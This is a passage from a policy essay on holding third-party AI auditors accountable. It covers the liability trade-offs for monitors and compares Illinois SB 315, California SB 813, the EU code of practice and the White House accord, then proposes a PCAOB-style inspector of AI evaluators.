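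Eckstein and Shapira give the example of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products caused a deadly listeria outbreak. An outside firm had audited its hygiene, and a company executive had told the board that those audits went well. The shareholders' case against Blue Bell's leaders ended in a $60 million settlement, but the outside auditors faced no consequences. Eckstein and Shapira complain that nobody found out whether the auditors had acted in bad faith, because their work stays hidden without a lawsuit or an official investigation. They know of no evidence that compliance firms lose business after such failures.

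The case against heavier liability is that good monitors might leave. A firm that can lose everything over one honest mistake may charge more, give up the work, or refuse risky clients, who may be the ones that most need monitoring.

Monitors that stay in the market may write defensive reports. Suppose a missed violation would cost a monitor $25 million in damages and an unnecessary warning would cost it $50,000 in goodwill. The monitor would then save money on average by including a warning whenever the chance of a violation was above 0.2 per cent. It would miss very few violations, but readers couldn't tell the serious warnings from the rest.

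There is some evidence that the monitors who leave tend to be the worse ones, though it concerns inspection and not lawsuits. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the 2002 reforms, and that they had worse inspection and peer-review records than those that stayed. The next auditors of their former clients were also more likely to warn that the company might fail. But American companies had plenty of other auditors to turn to, whereas AI developers have few evaluators, so even a small number leaving could do harm.

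Eckstein and Shapira would keep the requirement to show bad faith, but give shareholders earlier access to documents about the monitor's work. Courts would cap damages, perhaps at a percentage of the monitor's earnings, and reduce them where the company shared the blame. This compromise is sensible because it exposes misconduct without bankrupting a monitor over a single case. For AI evaluators, the heaviest penalties should fall on those who hide a finding, invent evidence or conceal a conflict of interest. Wrong forecasts should be penalised less, because evaluators who fear punishment for them will avoid making forecasts at all.

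### The rules for AI audits

By the autumn of 2026 two US states had passed laws on audits of AI developers, but only Illinois required the audits. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), this made Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI models. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records a House vote of 110 to none in favour of the bill.

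| Rule | Who may audit | Who checks the auditor | What the rule requires to be public | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A competent firm the developer hires; neither may have a financial interest in the other | Nobody | A summary and a redacted audit report | Up to $1 million for the developer's first violation and $3 million for later ones; none for the auditor |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Firms on a state registry, some with a further state designation; audits are optional | A state agency | The criteria for designation; SB 813 does not require publication of audits | Loss of designation |
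| EU code for general-purpose AI | Qualified outside evaluators the developer appoints | No separate inspector | Summaries of safety documents, where needed to deal with serious risks | Fines on the developer under the EU's AI Act |
| White House accord | An outside auditor, on terms the company negotiates | No inspector with legal powers | Not specified | None |

The audits in Illinois start in 2028 and apply to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the developer choose and pay the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must get all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read these materials on company premises and may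 restrict note-taking.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's rules on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers say how they will manage catastrophic risks. The developer writes its own framework, so an auditor could truthfully report that the developer had followed a weak one.

Some of the act's requirements make it harder to hide a poor audit. The report must describe the methods and the information reviewed, list the staff involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must also sign it. Signing gives the auditor something to lose, which partly addresses the problem of the partner whose stakes differ from the firm's.

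Nobody has the job of inspecting the auditor's work, and the act sets no penalty for a bad audit. As with New York City's hiring law, the fines fall on the company. The act bans developers from making materially false statements about their safety practices, but the ban does not cover auditors. Even for the developer, a first fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of a company large enough to fall under the audit rule.

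The state also receives only the redacted report. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version, although the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a model and for five years afterwards. The act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials might obtain one. A clear right to the full report would let the state check whether the redactions are misleading.

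The act protects employees who tell the state, federal authorities or certain people within the company about dangers, but it does not list the auditor among those recipients. An employee who thinks the auditor is looking in the wrong place would be safer telling the attorney general than the auditor.

California, by contrast, provides for disciplining auditors but does not require companies to hire one. The governor signed the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), on 9 September. By the start of 2028 a state agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. The grounds for suspension it must consider include misleading audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. Designated firms must report every year on their methods and changes to their funding. They may take payment from the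 companies they assess, at market rates and regardless of the result.

The companion law, AB 1405, sets up a registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

SB 813 encourages companies to volunteer for audits by making an audit that follows the state's standards relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system. A company seeking this evidence may prefer a lenient auditor, so the reliability of the audits depends heavily on how readily the agency suspends audit firms. The law doesn't require the agency to inspect a sample of audits. If the agency waits for complaints, it could miss violations, as New York City's regulator did.

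The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but signing it is one way for developers to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. Signatories agree to appoint qualified outside evaluators for models that pose the most serious risks. Exceptions include models similar to one already shown to be safe enough, and cases where the developer can't find a qualified evaluator after a proper search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that breach the underlying duties up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is far larger than Illinois', but it too falls on the developer and not the evaluator.

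Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, so a company that hires a weak auditor, or none, risks only embarrassment.

The federal licensing proposed in the FRONTIER Act would go further than any of these rules. DLA Piper describes a similar plan in a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, under which the government would also oversee the auditors it licenses. The FRONTIER Act was still a bill when its supporters promoted it in 2026, and any bill that Congress has not passed lapses when its session ends on 3 January 2027. A federal law could also replace the Illinois audits, because SB 315 lets a developer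 comply by following federal rules that the state considers at least as strict, provided they include independent audits.

Combining the Illinois duty to hire an auditor with California's power to remove one would be better than either law alone, but the developer could still choose the auditor it preferred from the approved list.

### An auditor of AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would give final approval to its standards. They also want tiered accreditation with separate endorsements for specialities, so that a firm qualified to review a company's security wouldn't automatically be qualified to test a model's knowledge of biology. Meanwhile, AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers would pay for independent studies of how good existing audits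 are.

Evidence from financial auditing supports the basic idea, but the PCAOB has advantages that an inspector of AI auditors would lack at first. It can check an audit against detailed standards and against a file that the auditor had to close soon after reporting. Illinois tells AI auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase that has a settled meaning for company accounts but not for AI safety.

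AEF-1, from a group of third-party evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, is an attempt to supply some of the missing standards. It sets minimum conditions for evaluators' independence, access and openness about their work. A shared minimum makes it easier for an evaluator to refuse bad terms, because the developer can't expect a rival evaluator to accept them. It also helps readers quickly spot evaluations done with too little time or freedom.

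Meeting those conditions doesn't make a conclusion correct, because an independent evaluator with good access can still choose the wrong test. AEF-1 is also voluntary, and evaluators wrote it for themselves, much as accounting firms ran the reviews that Arthur Andersen passed. Eckstein and Shapira cite research finding that self-regulation works only alongside frequent enforcement or market pressure. AEF-1 would be more useful if an outside inspector checked claims that evaluations meet it.

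Finding inspectors will be difficult. A technical inspectorate of ten people would be more than a fifth of METR's size. If it hired from METR and its peers, it would take people away from evaluations and have them judge former colleagues. Cooling-off periods would reduce that conflict of interest but also keep some of the few qualified people out of work that needs them.

Much of the inspection doesn't require an expert in AI, however. An ordinary auditor or lawyer could compare drafts with the final report, ask who requested each change and check whether the evaluator had disclosed its other business with the developer. Technical staff could concentrate on rerunning a random sample of tests from saved records, like the back-checks in Gujarat. This would catch invented or badly recorded results, but not a poor choice of test.

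The PCAOB oversees far too many audits to inspect them all, but there are so few evaluators that an AI inspector could probably look at every major report in its first few years, at least for signs of softening. If it recognised only one softened report in five, *c* would be 20 per cent, enough to deter softening in the first example.

The same shortage makes the heaviest penalty hard to use. Regulators would hesitate to ban one of the few organisations able to test for biological weapons risks, and the organisation would know it. Smaller penalties would be more believable. The inspector could publish its criticism of a particular report, bar the lead evaluator for a year or require a second evaluator on the next job. The inspector would also need funding that neither the evaluators nor the developers could withhold. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering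 its act, so it could fund inspections the same way if legislators gave the state that task before the first audits in 2028.
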